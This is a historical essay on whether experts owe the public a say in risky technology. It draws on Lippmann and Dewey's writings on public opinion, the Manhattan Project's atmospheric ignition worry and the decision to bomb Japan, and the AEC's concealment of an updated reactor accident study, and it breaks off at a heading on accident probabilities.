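# Expert contempt for public opinion and the democratic accountability of technical risk decisions

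## Insiders, outsiders and the terms of the dispute, 1922–1927

A technical risk decision is a choice to build, run, release or stop a technology that could harm people who did not make the choice. Engineers, scientists and officials have made such decisions about atomic weapons, nuclear reactors, altered organisms and suspect food, and a few companies now make them about frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Often the people deciding have judged that the public could not handle the facts or should not take part. That judgment is awkward in a democracy, where people in power must answer to voters even though most voters could not explain how a reactor works.

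The argument over expert contempt for public opinion took a lasting form in the United States between 1922 and 1927, in three books about public opinion. The books were not mainly about dangerous machines, so it helps to consider an example of such a machine first.

### Three questions in one decision

Suppose a company wants to run a chemical plant. Its engineers put the chance of a catastrophic accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, and they expect such an accident to kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is therefore 0.1 deaths a year.

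The multiplication gives a first estimate of the risk's size, but it leaves out a good deal. A plant that killed exactly one worker every decade would have the same expected toll as the company's plant, where almost every year passes without a death but a single accident kills a thousand people. The chance of an accident also depends on the number of plants. One plant running for 40 years has about a 0.4 percent chance of the accident. A hundred such plants over the same period, if their failures are independent, have about a one in three chance of at least one. Experts can do this kind of work and argue with each other about the inputs, which people without the data or the training mostly can't do.

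Whether the risk is acceptable is a different question, which depends on what the plant makes, what else could make it, and how much a steady benefit is worth against a small chance of disaster. People need some idea of the size of a risk to judge it sensibly, but knowing the failure rate of a valve doesn't help them judge those things.

Someone must also have the right to decide. Suppose the 1,000 people live downwind, while the customers and shareholders live elsewhere. If the residents and shareholders swapped places, the expected toll would still be 0.1 deaths a year, so nobody can work out from that figure who should bear the risk, or who may impose it on whom. Residents who oppose the plant may be disputing the 1 in 10,000, or they may accept it and object to the arrangement. An engineer who wrongly assumes they are disputing the number will send them more data when they want to know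 who gave the company permission.

### Contempt, concealment and accountability

Contempt for public opinion here means giving the public's view no weight because of who holds it, whatever the reasons for it. Suppose a resident writes to the company that the evacuation road floods every spring. An engineer who checks the road and finds that it stays dry is disagreeing with the resident, but one who throws the letter away because a resident wrote it is showing contempt, even if the road does stay dry. A rough test is whether the engineer would have looked into the same point if a colleague had raised it.

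Concealment means keeping a known risk from the people it affects, and it has four common forms. The company might withhold the accident estimate (secrecy) or publish it only after the license is granted (delay). It might advertise the 0.1 deaths a year and leave out the 1,000 (selective emphasis), or tell the town that the plant is safe with more confidence than the evidence allows (false reassurance). A manager can give false reassurance without lying, since he may believe it himself. Contempt and concealment don't always occur together. A company that respects its neighbors' intelligence may still hide a risk for money, and a contemptuous engineer can publish everything and ignore the replies.

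Democratic accountability is a duty to explain a decision to the public or its representatives, who can question it and impose consequences. Arrangements that look like accountability often lack one of these parts. A plant manager may read out a statement and leave without taking questions. An inspector may be able to see every document and question the manager but have no power to close the plant. A manager may answer fully to his own board but not to the people who live downwind.

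### Why the outsider cannot judge the substance

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the case for leaving decisions with insiders in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that everyone is an outsider to all but a few aspects of modern life, without the time, attention or equipment to judge the rest. The media scholar Michael Schudson (2008), in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, quotes the passages that bear on experts. Lippmann wanted government bureaus of fact-finders, modeled on the Census Bureau and the Geological Survey, to report to elected and appointed officials but not to set policy. He thought an expert's power should depend on "not caring, in his expert self, what decision is made." He even gave experts a kind of constituency of people who have no vote, including people not yet born.

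Lippmann's argument was gloomier three years later in *The Phantom Public* (1925), which began with a citizen who cannot do what democratic theory asks of him. In Chicago's 1923 mayoral election, only 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible voters voted, and some of the abstainers told interviewers that they had not known there was an election. National turnout at presidential elections had fallen from about 81 percent in 1896 to 52 percent in 1920, while reformers gave people more things to vote on. Lippmann wrote that public business was his main interest, yet he could not keep up with it and had never met a president or a professor of political science who could. He thought better schooling would not solve the problem either, because new problems arise faster than teachers can learn about them and teach them.

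Lippmann then separated doing a thing from having an opinion about how others should do it. A farmer who plants wheat, or an executive who runs a railroad, deals with details and sees results. Someone with an opinion about the railroads can only support or oppose the people who run them. For Lippmann, the public is just whoever takes an interest in an affair and can affect it only in that way. Its membership changes with the issue. Farmers are part of the public in a railroad strike, and the strikers may be part of the public when Congress takes up a farm tariff.

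From this, Lippmann distinguished insiders from outsiders by their position. He called it superficial to conclude from voters' ignorance, as earlier critics of democracy had, that nature makes a few people fit to rule and the rest fit to obey. Insiders can decide because their position lets them understand the problem and act on it, and they need not be better people. The outsider is "necessarily ignorant, usually irrelevant and often meddlesome," like someone trying to steer a ship from dry land. Because competence "exists only in relation to function," even excellent scientists and car manufacturers become outsiders as soon as they leave their own work, which is why, he said, they so often talk nonsense about politics. Public officials, too, are outsiders to most of the problems that reach them.

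If we take Lippmann's premise seriously, it applies to the engineers at the chemical plant too. They are insiders on valves and pressures, but they are as much outsiders as anybody on whether the town's hospital could cope with a thousand casualties, or what the residents would want in return for the risk. The premise supports leaving the failure estimate to the engineers, but it gives them no claim to settle the other questions.

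What he left to the public was a judgment of conduct. Since outsiders can't assess the merits, they should look at how the parties behave, and he proposed some tests for doing so:

- Under the test of assent, the public asks whether the people who must live under a rule have agreed to it. Open protest and widespread disobedience are signs that they have not.
- Under the test of inquiry, the public asks which party is least willing to submit its whole claim to examination and abide by the result.
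- A proposed new rule should be clear enough for breaches to show, people should be able to amend it by consent, and they should get due notice of any amendment.

Under the assent test, Lippmann held that the public may fairly condemn someone who had time to consult those concerned but broke an existing rule without asking them because he "knew what was best," however good his intentions. The inquiry test would serve the people downwind quite well, since they need not check the 1 in 10,000 themselves if they can see whether the company will let outside engineers check it. Lippmann acknowledged that welcoming inquiry shows that a party is sincere, not that it is right, and that the public learns nothing from the test when every party welcomes inquiry. Where no such test applies, he thought the public should stay out.

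He was surprisingly relaxed about secrecy for a journalist. He observed that leaders routinely ration the truth, and he was willing to trust a statesman who told him that full disclosure would be unsafe. He wrote that "there is nothing misleading in a frank refusal to tell." He thought the harm came when leaders pretended to be telling everything.

Lippmann's tone can certainly be contemptuous, but he took complaints seriously, unlike an engineer who throws away a letter from the public. He wanted the public put in its place so that individuals could live free of the trampling of "a bewildered herd." He gave outsiders' opinions on the merits almost no weight, but he gave their protest a lot. He wrote that people who will take a personal risk to criticize a rule probably have an arguable case, even if their argument is wrong and their remedy foolish.

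### What the people affected know

The philosopher John Dewey (1927), in *The Public and Its Problems*, accepted much of this. In a footnote he credited both of Lippmann's books for ideas used throughout his own, even where he reached different conclusions. His examples of public bafflement are as bleak as Lippmann's. After the First World War the American government had to decide what to do with its nitrogen plant at Muscle Shoals, which could supply both fertilizer for farms and nitrogen for armies. The choice involved chemistry, agriculture, industry and finance. Dewey asked how many voters could assess all of these, or would have the time if they could, and noted that the legislators were stuck as well.

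Dewey disagreed with Lippmann about what a public is. He considered a deal between two people private if its consequences stayed between them. If the consequences reached others, and were serious and lasting enough to give those others an interest in controlling them, the others formed a public. By this definition, the people downwind of a chemical plant are its public because it could kill them, whether or not they follow the news about it. Dewey worried that such a public often fails to recognize itself, because the effects of modern industry spread so far and so indirectly that people suffer them without tracing them to a source.

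Dewey also presented a strong version of the case for experts, which held that sanitation, housing, transport and city planning are technical questions, as much as the design of an engine is, and that counting votes does not help answer them. He thought this argument had force for administration. But it assumes that somebody has already settled the general policy the experts will carry out, and that the experts' own policies would be wise and benevolent.

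His practical objection was that if ordinary people are as ignorant, jealous and unstable as the critics allege, they are even less suited to submitting quietly to rule by intellectuals. The experts would need allies, so they would have to either serve big economic interests or side with the masses, who would then have a share in government after all.

Dewey's weightier objection was that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are meant to serve, and end up with a private kind of knowledge "which in social matters is not knowledge at all." He wrote that the person wearing the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. In his view, voting and majority rule are valuable largely because politicians who need a majority must first consult and persuade people, and in doing so learn what is troubling them.

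Dewey therefore divided the work differently from a government by experts. Experts should investigate and make the facts known. The public does not need the skill to investigate, but it must be able to judge what the facts mean for its common concerns. Dewey thought nobody could yet know how capable the public was of this, because secrecy, bias and propaganda deprived people of the material for good judgment. He was confident that the public would do better once inquiry and publicity replaced them. By this reasoning, a company that hides its accident estimate can hardly justify doing so by citing the town's ignorance of the danger.

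His remedy was to improve the conditions for debate and, beyond that, to revive local communities where people talk face to face. He admitted that he could not predict whether this revival would happen.

### A debate assembled sixty years later

Schudson makes a strong case that the debate many later writers have found in these books, between a democrat and an enemy of democracy, is mostly an invention of the years 1986 to 1996. Dewey reviewed both of Lippmann's books favorably in *The New Republic*, then gave the lectures that became his own book. Lippmann never replied, and Schudson knows of no contemporary who treated the reviews as a notable confrontation. Dewey does not seem to have seen Lippmann as an enemy of democracy either. His review of *The Phantom Public* called it "a statement of faith in a pruned and temperate democratic theory."

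Schudson traces the later picture largely to James Carey, an influential scholar of journalism. Carey compared the two men fairly in 1982, but by 1987 he was describing a Lippmann who wanted "a new order of samurai," a class of experts, to mold the public mind. Schudson could not find the samurai in Lippmann's writing; the phrase seems to go back to H. G. Wells. Schudson suspects, but does not claim to prove, that the reading caught on because scholars who found Reagan's America incomprehensible were looking for the moment when the country had lost its public life.

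Carey misunderstood the experts' job in *Public Opinion*, which is to describe the world to officials, who then make the decisions. That makes Lippmann a poor precedent for epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, which later philosophers have defended. But Schudson points out that Lippmann was in one way more elitist than his critics realized, since his experts bypass the public and report to officials. Schudson also agrees that Lippmann trusted experts too much.

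Schudson's defense of Lippmann goes too far when it attributes the phrase about the "necessarily ignorant" outsider to the critics Lippmann was rejecting. The sentence in *The Phantom Public* is Lippmann's own. He rejected the idea that most people are born unfit to govern, but he also believed that nearly everyone, himself included, is ignorant and in the way on most questions.

### The two arguments against each other

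Lippmann and Dewey disagreed less than is often supposed. Both wanted experts to supply facts and leave policy to others. They disagreed about who should receive the facts, and about whether the public should judge only the conduct of the parties to a dispute or also what the facts mean for its own life.

The chemical plant is a hard case for Dewey because, unlike a bad shoe that pinches every day, a plant with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster causes no pain until it explodes. The people downwind know which road floods and which neighbors could not leave without help, so they may be able to help the engineers judge whether 1,000 deaths is the right figure. They also know what they would accept in exchange for the jobs, but they depend on others to estimate the chance of disaster. Nor will the public keep watching a quiet chemical plant for 40 years. Dewey himself found that even over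 streetcars, which people rode every day, city politics usually showed a burst of interest and then indifference.

The same plant is, I think it is fair to say, harder still for Lippmann.

 

Lippmann's public gets involved only when somebody objects, and nobody objects to a danger they have never heard of. A company that concealed its accident estimate would pass his test of assent every year until the accident. No one could apply his test of inquiry either, because it requires a dispute. Lippmann compared the public to a theatergoer who arrives in the middle of the third act, which is too late when the harm cannot be reversed.

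Lippmann's 1922 proposal for fact-finding bureaus was a partial answer, since their staff could discover the danger and warn officials even if the town didn't know about it. That works if the fact-finders don't care what the officials decide. The engineers who designed the plant do care, and almost everyone who understands a new technology may have a stake in it. The proposal therefore depends largely on whether disinterested experts exist and can get access to the files.

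Lippmann thought the best settlements come from the parties directly involved, because "they alone know what the trouble really is." This is close to Dewey's point that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches. But Lippmann's examples are mostly parties who can bargain, such as employers and unions. People living downwind of a plant are involved because it could kill them, but they are also outsiders because they know little about it. Dewey's definition of a public gives them a claim to be heard before anything goes wrong. His argument seems better on whether the risk is acceptable, and Lippmann's seems better on how large the risk is.

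Emergencies pose a problem for both accounts. Lippmann excused the innovator who truly had no time to seek assent, as long as nobody treated the exception as a new rule. He also thought that a country cannot fight a war democratically, since danger calls for swift and concerted action. He noticed that people accept undemocratic action in peacetime too when national defense or public safety seems to be at stake. But he did not explain how outsiders could tell a real emergency from a convenient one if the insiders keep the evidence to themselves. Dewey's reliance on publicity has the same problem, because the insiders say they cannot release the facts that people would need to judge whether the emergency is real.

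## The atomic bomb and decisions made in secret, 1942–1946

Between 1942 and 1945, the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb, worked in a grave emergency because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. They and the officials above them had to judge whether it was safe to explode such a bomb anywhere on Earth, and later whether to drop one on a city. Hardly anyone outside the project knew that these decisions were being made.

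### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, led a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley who were considering a weapon more powerful than an atomic bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The group wondered whether the heat of a fission explosion could start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a vessel of deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Edward Teller, a member of the group, then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy, and if that energy made more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

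Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely," as he recalled in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller later had Emil Konopinski go over it much more thoroughly at Los Alamos. The best-known version of the argument is report LA-602, which Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin finished in August 1946. That was a year after the first test, so the report can't have reassured anyone beforehand, although the earlier reasoning was probably much the same.

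The physicists argued that air heated by an atomic bomb would not keep burning, because it would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. The bomb heats the air until its atoms separate into bare nuclei and free electrons. Some nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, which adds energy. But the nuclei also pass energy to the electrons, which give it off as radiation when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes and can't help other nuclei fuse. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a "safety factor" at each temperature by dividing the energy lost by the energy gained. If the factor is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out, but below 1 the reaction could spread.

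Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such energies, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that almost every sufficiently energetic collision ended in fusion, and that each fusion released as much energy as the likely reactions could yield. Even so, at lower temperatures the energy losses were thousands of times larger than the gains. But the ratio fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees, which they found disquieting.

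No bomb could heat a large enough volume of air to the temperature needed for a chain reaction. The heated air would have to form a ball about 57 meters in radius, because the particles from fusion would escape anything smaller before giving up their energy. Heating it would take well over a million kilograms of nuclear explosive, even if all of it fissioned and all the energy went into the air, when in practice perhaps 1 percent would. The bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic meters, according to a passage that appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, and even then a further loss of energy, from electrons to light, would make a chain reaction in air "impossible."

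They ended less confidently. They could not rule out "some other less simple mode of burning," and they warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and no satisfactory experiments supported it.

### Three in a million, or impossible

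A safety factor of 1.6 means that the air cannot ignite if the assumptions behind the factor hold, but it does not measure how likely a disaster is if they fail. The most famous number from the episode, however, is a probability. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about a conversation with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million," and it was slightly lower. With somewhat more than two billion people alive at the time, that limit equals about 7,000 expected deaths. As with the chemical plant, the expected number of deaths leaves out what matters most, which here is that nobody would have survived.

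Bethe rejected the idea of a threshold. He wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976 that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," and said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

Bethe is the better witness, since he did one of the calculations himself. The three-in-a-million figure comes second-hand, in Buck's paraphrase. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, also points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of an interview there was. The fear still seems to have been Compton's. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind." But Bethe told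 Horgan that Compton, the official whom Oppenheimer had warned, was never shown his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If Bethe was right, Compton never saw the work that settled the question, and his threshold can hardly have governed it.

The accounts disagree even about when Oppenheimer visited. Ball says he took the train from Los Alamos to Michigan in July 1943. Bethe agreed with Horgan that it was 1942, which fits the other evidence better. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a history of early fusion research, dates the Berkeley meeting to July 1942 and mentions a summary of it that Oppenheimer wrote that August.

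The Trinity test, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, was the first atomic explosion. Bethe said he was completely certain beforehand that it would not ignite the atmosphere. He worried that the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would burn. James Conant, a chemist and senior adviser to the project, was evidently a little less sure than Bethe, because when the flash lasted much longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited. That October, Teller assured Fermi that a fusion bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the fusion bomb, so he had some reason to make the earlier risk look larger by comparison.

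Ord worries that the calculation ruling out ignition of the atmosphere could have been wrong. In 1954 the Los Alamos physicists expected a fusion bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded about three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. They made this error even though they had spent longer on the calculation and knew more about fusion by then. Ord therefore doubts that anyone in 1945 could have put the chance of a major error below 1 percent, which he thinks was the least they should have demanded. An error as large as Castle Bravo's would not have ignited the atmosphere, because no real bomb came close to heating enough air. Bethe was right about the physics, but people outside the project did not know they were depending on him to be right.

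### Who could have objected

Before the test, only other people on the project could have objected. Ord notes that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so this calculation got less outside scrutiny than a typical academic paper does. The people checking it also wanted the bomb for their country, which made wishful thinking easier. He suggests that a separate group could have worked on the problem independently, and that a "red team" could have made the strongest case for stopping. Both could have worked in secret within the project, so secrecy doesn't explain why it had no such team.

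In March 1946, before a series of tests in the Pacific that included an underwater explosion, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether the ocean might explode. Bridgman would soon win a Nobel Prize for work on high pressures, but he wrote as "an outsider" to nuclear physics, which is how Lippmann would have classed him. He found the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" exceedingly weak. Even more than an exploding ocean, he feared the public learning that scientists had been casual about the danger, which he thought might lead to a revolt against science itself. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

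Bethe addressed the question in the *Bulletin* that same month, but the public couldn't check the calculation because LA-602 remained classified until 1973, according to Nautilus. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in the *Bulletin*, relying on Buck's figure. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote scornfully of Dudley's "confusion" about physics. He also reported that very conservative calculations showed ignition to be completely impossible, even with unrealistically powerful bombs. His letter expressed rude disagreement rather than contempt, but it was classified, as Inside Science recounts.

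By 1945 most of the physicists believed there was no risk to conceal from the public, but they did conceal that they had needed to check. Lippmann saw nothing misleading in a frank refusal to tell, but such a refusal requires somebody who knows enough to ask. Hitler seems to have heard of a similar worry. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a fission reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted." But Ball thinks Germany neglected the bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time.

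### Whether to drop it on Japan

The second decision divided the insiders. By May 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the Interim Committee was advising the Secretary of War on how to use the bomb. Its members were officials and science administrators, and it took technical advice from a Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that on June 1 the committee also heard from executives of DuPont, Westinghouse and two other companies.

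At the Chicago laboratory, seven scientists under the physicist James Franck had been working on a different plan. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they had become "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. Other countries already knew the basic physics, they argued, and could overcome the American lead in three or four years whatever the United States kept secret. Lasting safety would therefore need an international agreement, and a surprise attack on Japan might destroy the trust needed to reach one. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. Even if an agreement was hopeless and an arms race was coming anyway,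 they argued, it was better to reveal nothing yet and lengthen the American lead.

Franck and colleagues took public opinion seriously, which was unusual for people with this much secret knowledge. Polls had shown that Americans opposed using poison gas against Japan even if it would shorten the war. Franck and colleagues thought it partly irrational to find gas more revolting than explosives, but they counted the objection anyway. They doubted that Americans who understood the bomb would support being the first to use it on civilians. Some officials expected Congress and the taxpayers to demand a return on their money. Franck and colleagues replied that people could understand preparing a weapon for use only in an extreme emergency. Military censors inked out one sentence of the report and softened another that had said the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone."

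In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (June 16, 1945), the Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence wanted the United States to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. But they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," and they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that, as scientists, they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

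The disclaimer fits Lippmann's wish for experts who did not care what officials decided, but it is hard to reconcile with the recommendation. Physicists could say how bright a demonstration would be, but whether it would sway Japan's leaders was a political and military question. The Scientific Panel had also said that its views were closer to those of colleagues who stressed saving American lives than to those of colleagues who wanted a demonstration. On June 21 the Interim Committee agreed with the Panel. It concluded, according to Atomic Archive's summary, that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

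In July Compton had Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
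| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep everything as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

About 83 percent of those polled chose some kind of demonstration. Their intent is less clear, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a blast over an empty bay or a bomb on a naval base. Only 13 percent wanted no military use at all. The poll covered one laboratory and did not include the scientists who built the weapon at Los Alamos.

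The physicist Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, appealed directly to the president. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, opens with the point that the American people did not know of discoveries that might soon affect them. Szilard and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. They also asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Truman was at the Potsdam conference and very probably never saw the petition, which ended up in the Army's files. The bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6. The Army's files also hold two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials used the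 lists to retaliate.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

While Germany was in the war, the case for secrecy was strong, and Szilard himself had been among the first to make it. In the spring of 1939 he tried to stop Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in France from publishing evidence that a chain reaction was possible. They published anyway, and by Ord's account German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second article. Szilard later persuaded American physicists to keep quiet about graphite, which can make a reactor work. German physicists had given up on graphite because they had measured it wrongly. They never learned of their mistake and kept depending on a single supply of heavy water, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. An open debate in America about whether to build the bomb would have revealed to Germany that American physicists thought it could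 work.

This reason no longer applied once Germany surrendered, but the secrecy continued. One remaining argument for it was that surprise would help end the war with Japan. Secrecy had already failed to keep the essentials of the bomb from the Soviet Union, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed them on. The Soviet government knew far more about the bomb than American voters did. Secrecy had also slowed the American program. Lyman Briggs, who ran it in its early years, kept a crucial British report on the bomb from his own scientists for five months.

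Publishing the technical details would have helped an enemy, but people could have debated whether to warn Japan with few of those details. A public debate in July 1945 would still have revealed the weapon. However, a few members of Congress could have heard Franck and the Panel debate the question in a closed session, which would have involved some elected representatives without telling Japan anything.

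### Civilian control, continued secrecy

After Hiroshima the scientists took their arguments to the public. They founded the *Bulletin*, helped make a film about the dangers of atomic war, and lobbied Congress. Even the Scientific Panel became more willing to discuss politics. On August 17, *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) gave the Secretary of War the panel's opinions on national security, two months after the panel had disclaimed special competence in such matters.

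Many of the scientists fought a bill, backed by the War Department, that would have left the armed forces with a large role in atomic energy. They got much of what they wanted in the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The Act put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. But it kept data on making nuclear weapons and their materials secret unless the commission chose to release it.

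Elected representatives could now question the people who made the decisions, but voters had little way of telling whether their representatives asked the right questions. *The Hell Bomb*, a book about the hydrogen bomb, includes a complaint that a citizen who tried to form a view on national security ran into a "high wall of secrecy." The critic accepted that some military information had to stay secret but thought the government was hiding far more. The Act's secrecy rules also covered the use of nuclear material to produce power, so they applied to civilian reactors, whose safety the same commission would later have to judge.

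## Reactors and the space shuttle under outside review, 1957–1986

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the conflicting jobs of encouraging companies to build reactors and making sure the reactors were safe. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, an official history of reactor regulation, lists promoter, subsidizer, inspector and enforcer among the AEC's roles. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, also wanted nuclear power to grow, so anyone at the AEC who judged a reactor too dangerous would be hindering a goal that the agency and the committee shared.

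### The worst case and the insurance

Manufacturers and power companies wanted protection against the cost of a catastrophe before they went ahead with reactors. Private insurers would cover only $60 million, so the Joint Committee planned a law under which the government would cover more. The committee first asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The AEC passed these questions to scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which it funded.

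Brookhaven answered in March 1957 with a report known as WASH-740. Its worst case assumed that a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat released a large amount of radioactive material in very unfavorable conditions. The scientists estimated that this could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage. They thought such an accident very unlikely, but they had no record of accidents from which to calculate the odds. Their best guess was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion a year for each reactor. For a hundred reactors running for 40 years, the chance of such an accident would be between 1 in 25 and 1 in 250,000.

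Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. It added $500 million of government cover to the private insurance and capped liability at the total of $560 million, which was 8 percent of the worst-case damage. Victims would have to appeal to Congress for losses above the cap. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had suggested the $500 million, a figure Walker calls rather arbitrary.

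The AEC published WASH-740, so anyone could compare its damage estimates with the liability cap. People could also see that the industry called its reactors safe but did not want to build them without the law. John Saylor, a congressman from a coal-mining district, made this argument in 1964. His district gave him a reason to oppose nuclear power, but people could follow his argument without understanding reactors. Lippmann thought outsiders could make this sort of judgment about conduct.

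### A report that officially did not exist

The Price-Anderson Act was due to expire in 1967. At a 1964 hearing, Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee, casually asked whether the AEC would update WASH-740 before seeking an extension. Ramey, by then one of the AEC's five commissioners, said it would.

Clifford Beck, a physicist and the AEC's deputy director of regulation, led a committee of officials to guide the Brookhaven scientists. Some expected more favorable results than in 1957 because engineers had learned a lot about reactors since then. The officials wanted an objective report but also worried about "over-pessimism, which might produce great difficulties in gaining public acceptance."

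The results were worse this time because the new reactors were much larger and held more radioactive material. The Brookhaven scientists again assumed that the safety systems failed, and one of their estimates was 45,000 deaths. They soon decided to leave deaths and injuries out of the report because the numbers were so uncertain and bound to cause an emotional reaction. In December 1964 Kenneth Downes, who led the work at Brookhaven, told Beck's committee that an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

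Beck hoped that a low probability would balance these consequences, and he asked Planning Research Corporation to calculate one. Its analysts had records of 1,500 reactor-years, the total number of years that all the reactors had run. From these they could be 95 percent sure only that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500, because even at that rate there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years. A second estimate, which relied partly on expert judgment, put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion, according to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). The AEC's regulatory staff decided that both estimates were useless.

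The AEC needed to describe a frightening possible accident to show why the industry still needed the Price-Anderson Act, but doing so would help the opponents of nuclear power. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that developed reactors, predicted that opponents would quote the worst case and ignore anything the AEC said about how unlikely it was. Beck proposed publishing a short summary without numbers, then a separate detailed report some months later. He also showed the drafts to the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, whose reviewers wanted them reduced to a few bland phrases.

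Another commissioner, John Palfrey, objected. The AEC was considering reactors inside cities while telling Congress that the industry needed special insurance. He told his colleagues that this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations, but not small enough" for the companies to bear themselves. He said that withholding the Brookhaven reports would make the AEC look even worse.

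He lost the argument. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter after showing Holifield a draft. Seaborg stressed how unlikely a major accident was, admitted that the damage could be "substantially more" than WASH-740 had found, and gave no figures. Congress extended the act for ten years.

The AEC then hid the study's existence. Ramey persuaded the editors of *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, not to print anything about it. David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for a copy. Palfrey, who had wanted to publish, replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." This was true only in the sense that nobody had turned the drafts into a final report. That spring, the AEC and the coal lobby, which each knew something about the other's dangers, had also made an unwritten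 agreement. Coal's representatives would stop attacking nuclear power over safety, and the AEC would stop attacking coal over air pollution. Walker cannot tell whether the AEC had the Brookhaven study in mind when it made the agreement.

The officials' fear was reasonable, since opponents of nuclear power did quote WASH-740 for years, often without its qualifications. But the AEC let the industry read and criticize the drafts while it misled a citizen who asked to see them, so access depended on whose side people were on. Walker thinks the suppression was understandable and probably inevitable, but also "inept as well as ill-advised," because too many people knew about the work. He adds that the drafts contained no vital new insights that other scientists needed. That is a fair defense of withholding the drafts from scientists, but not from people living near reactors, who might have wanted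 to know that the AEC's own worst case had become much worse. The AEC released the study in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue.

### Working out the chance of an accident

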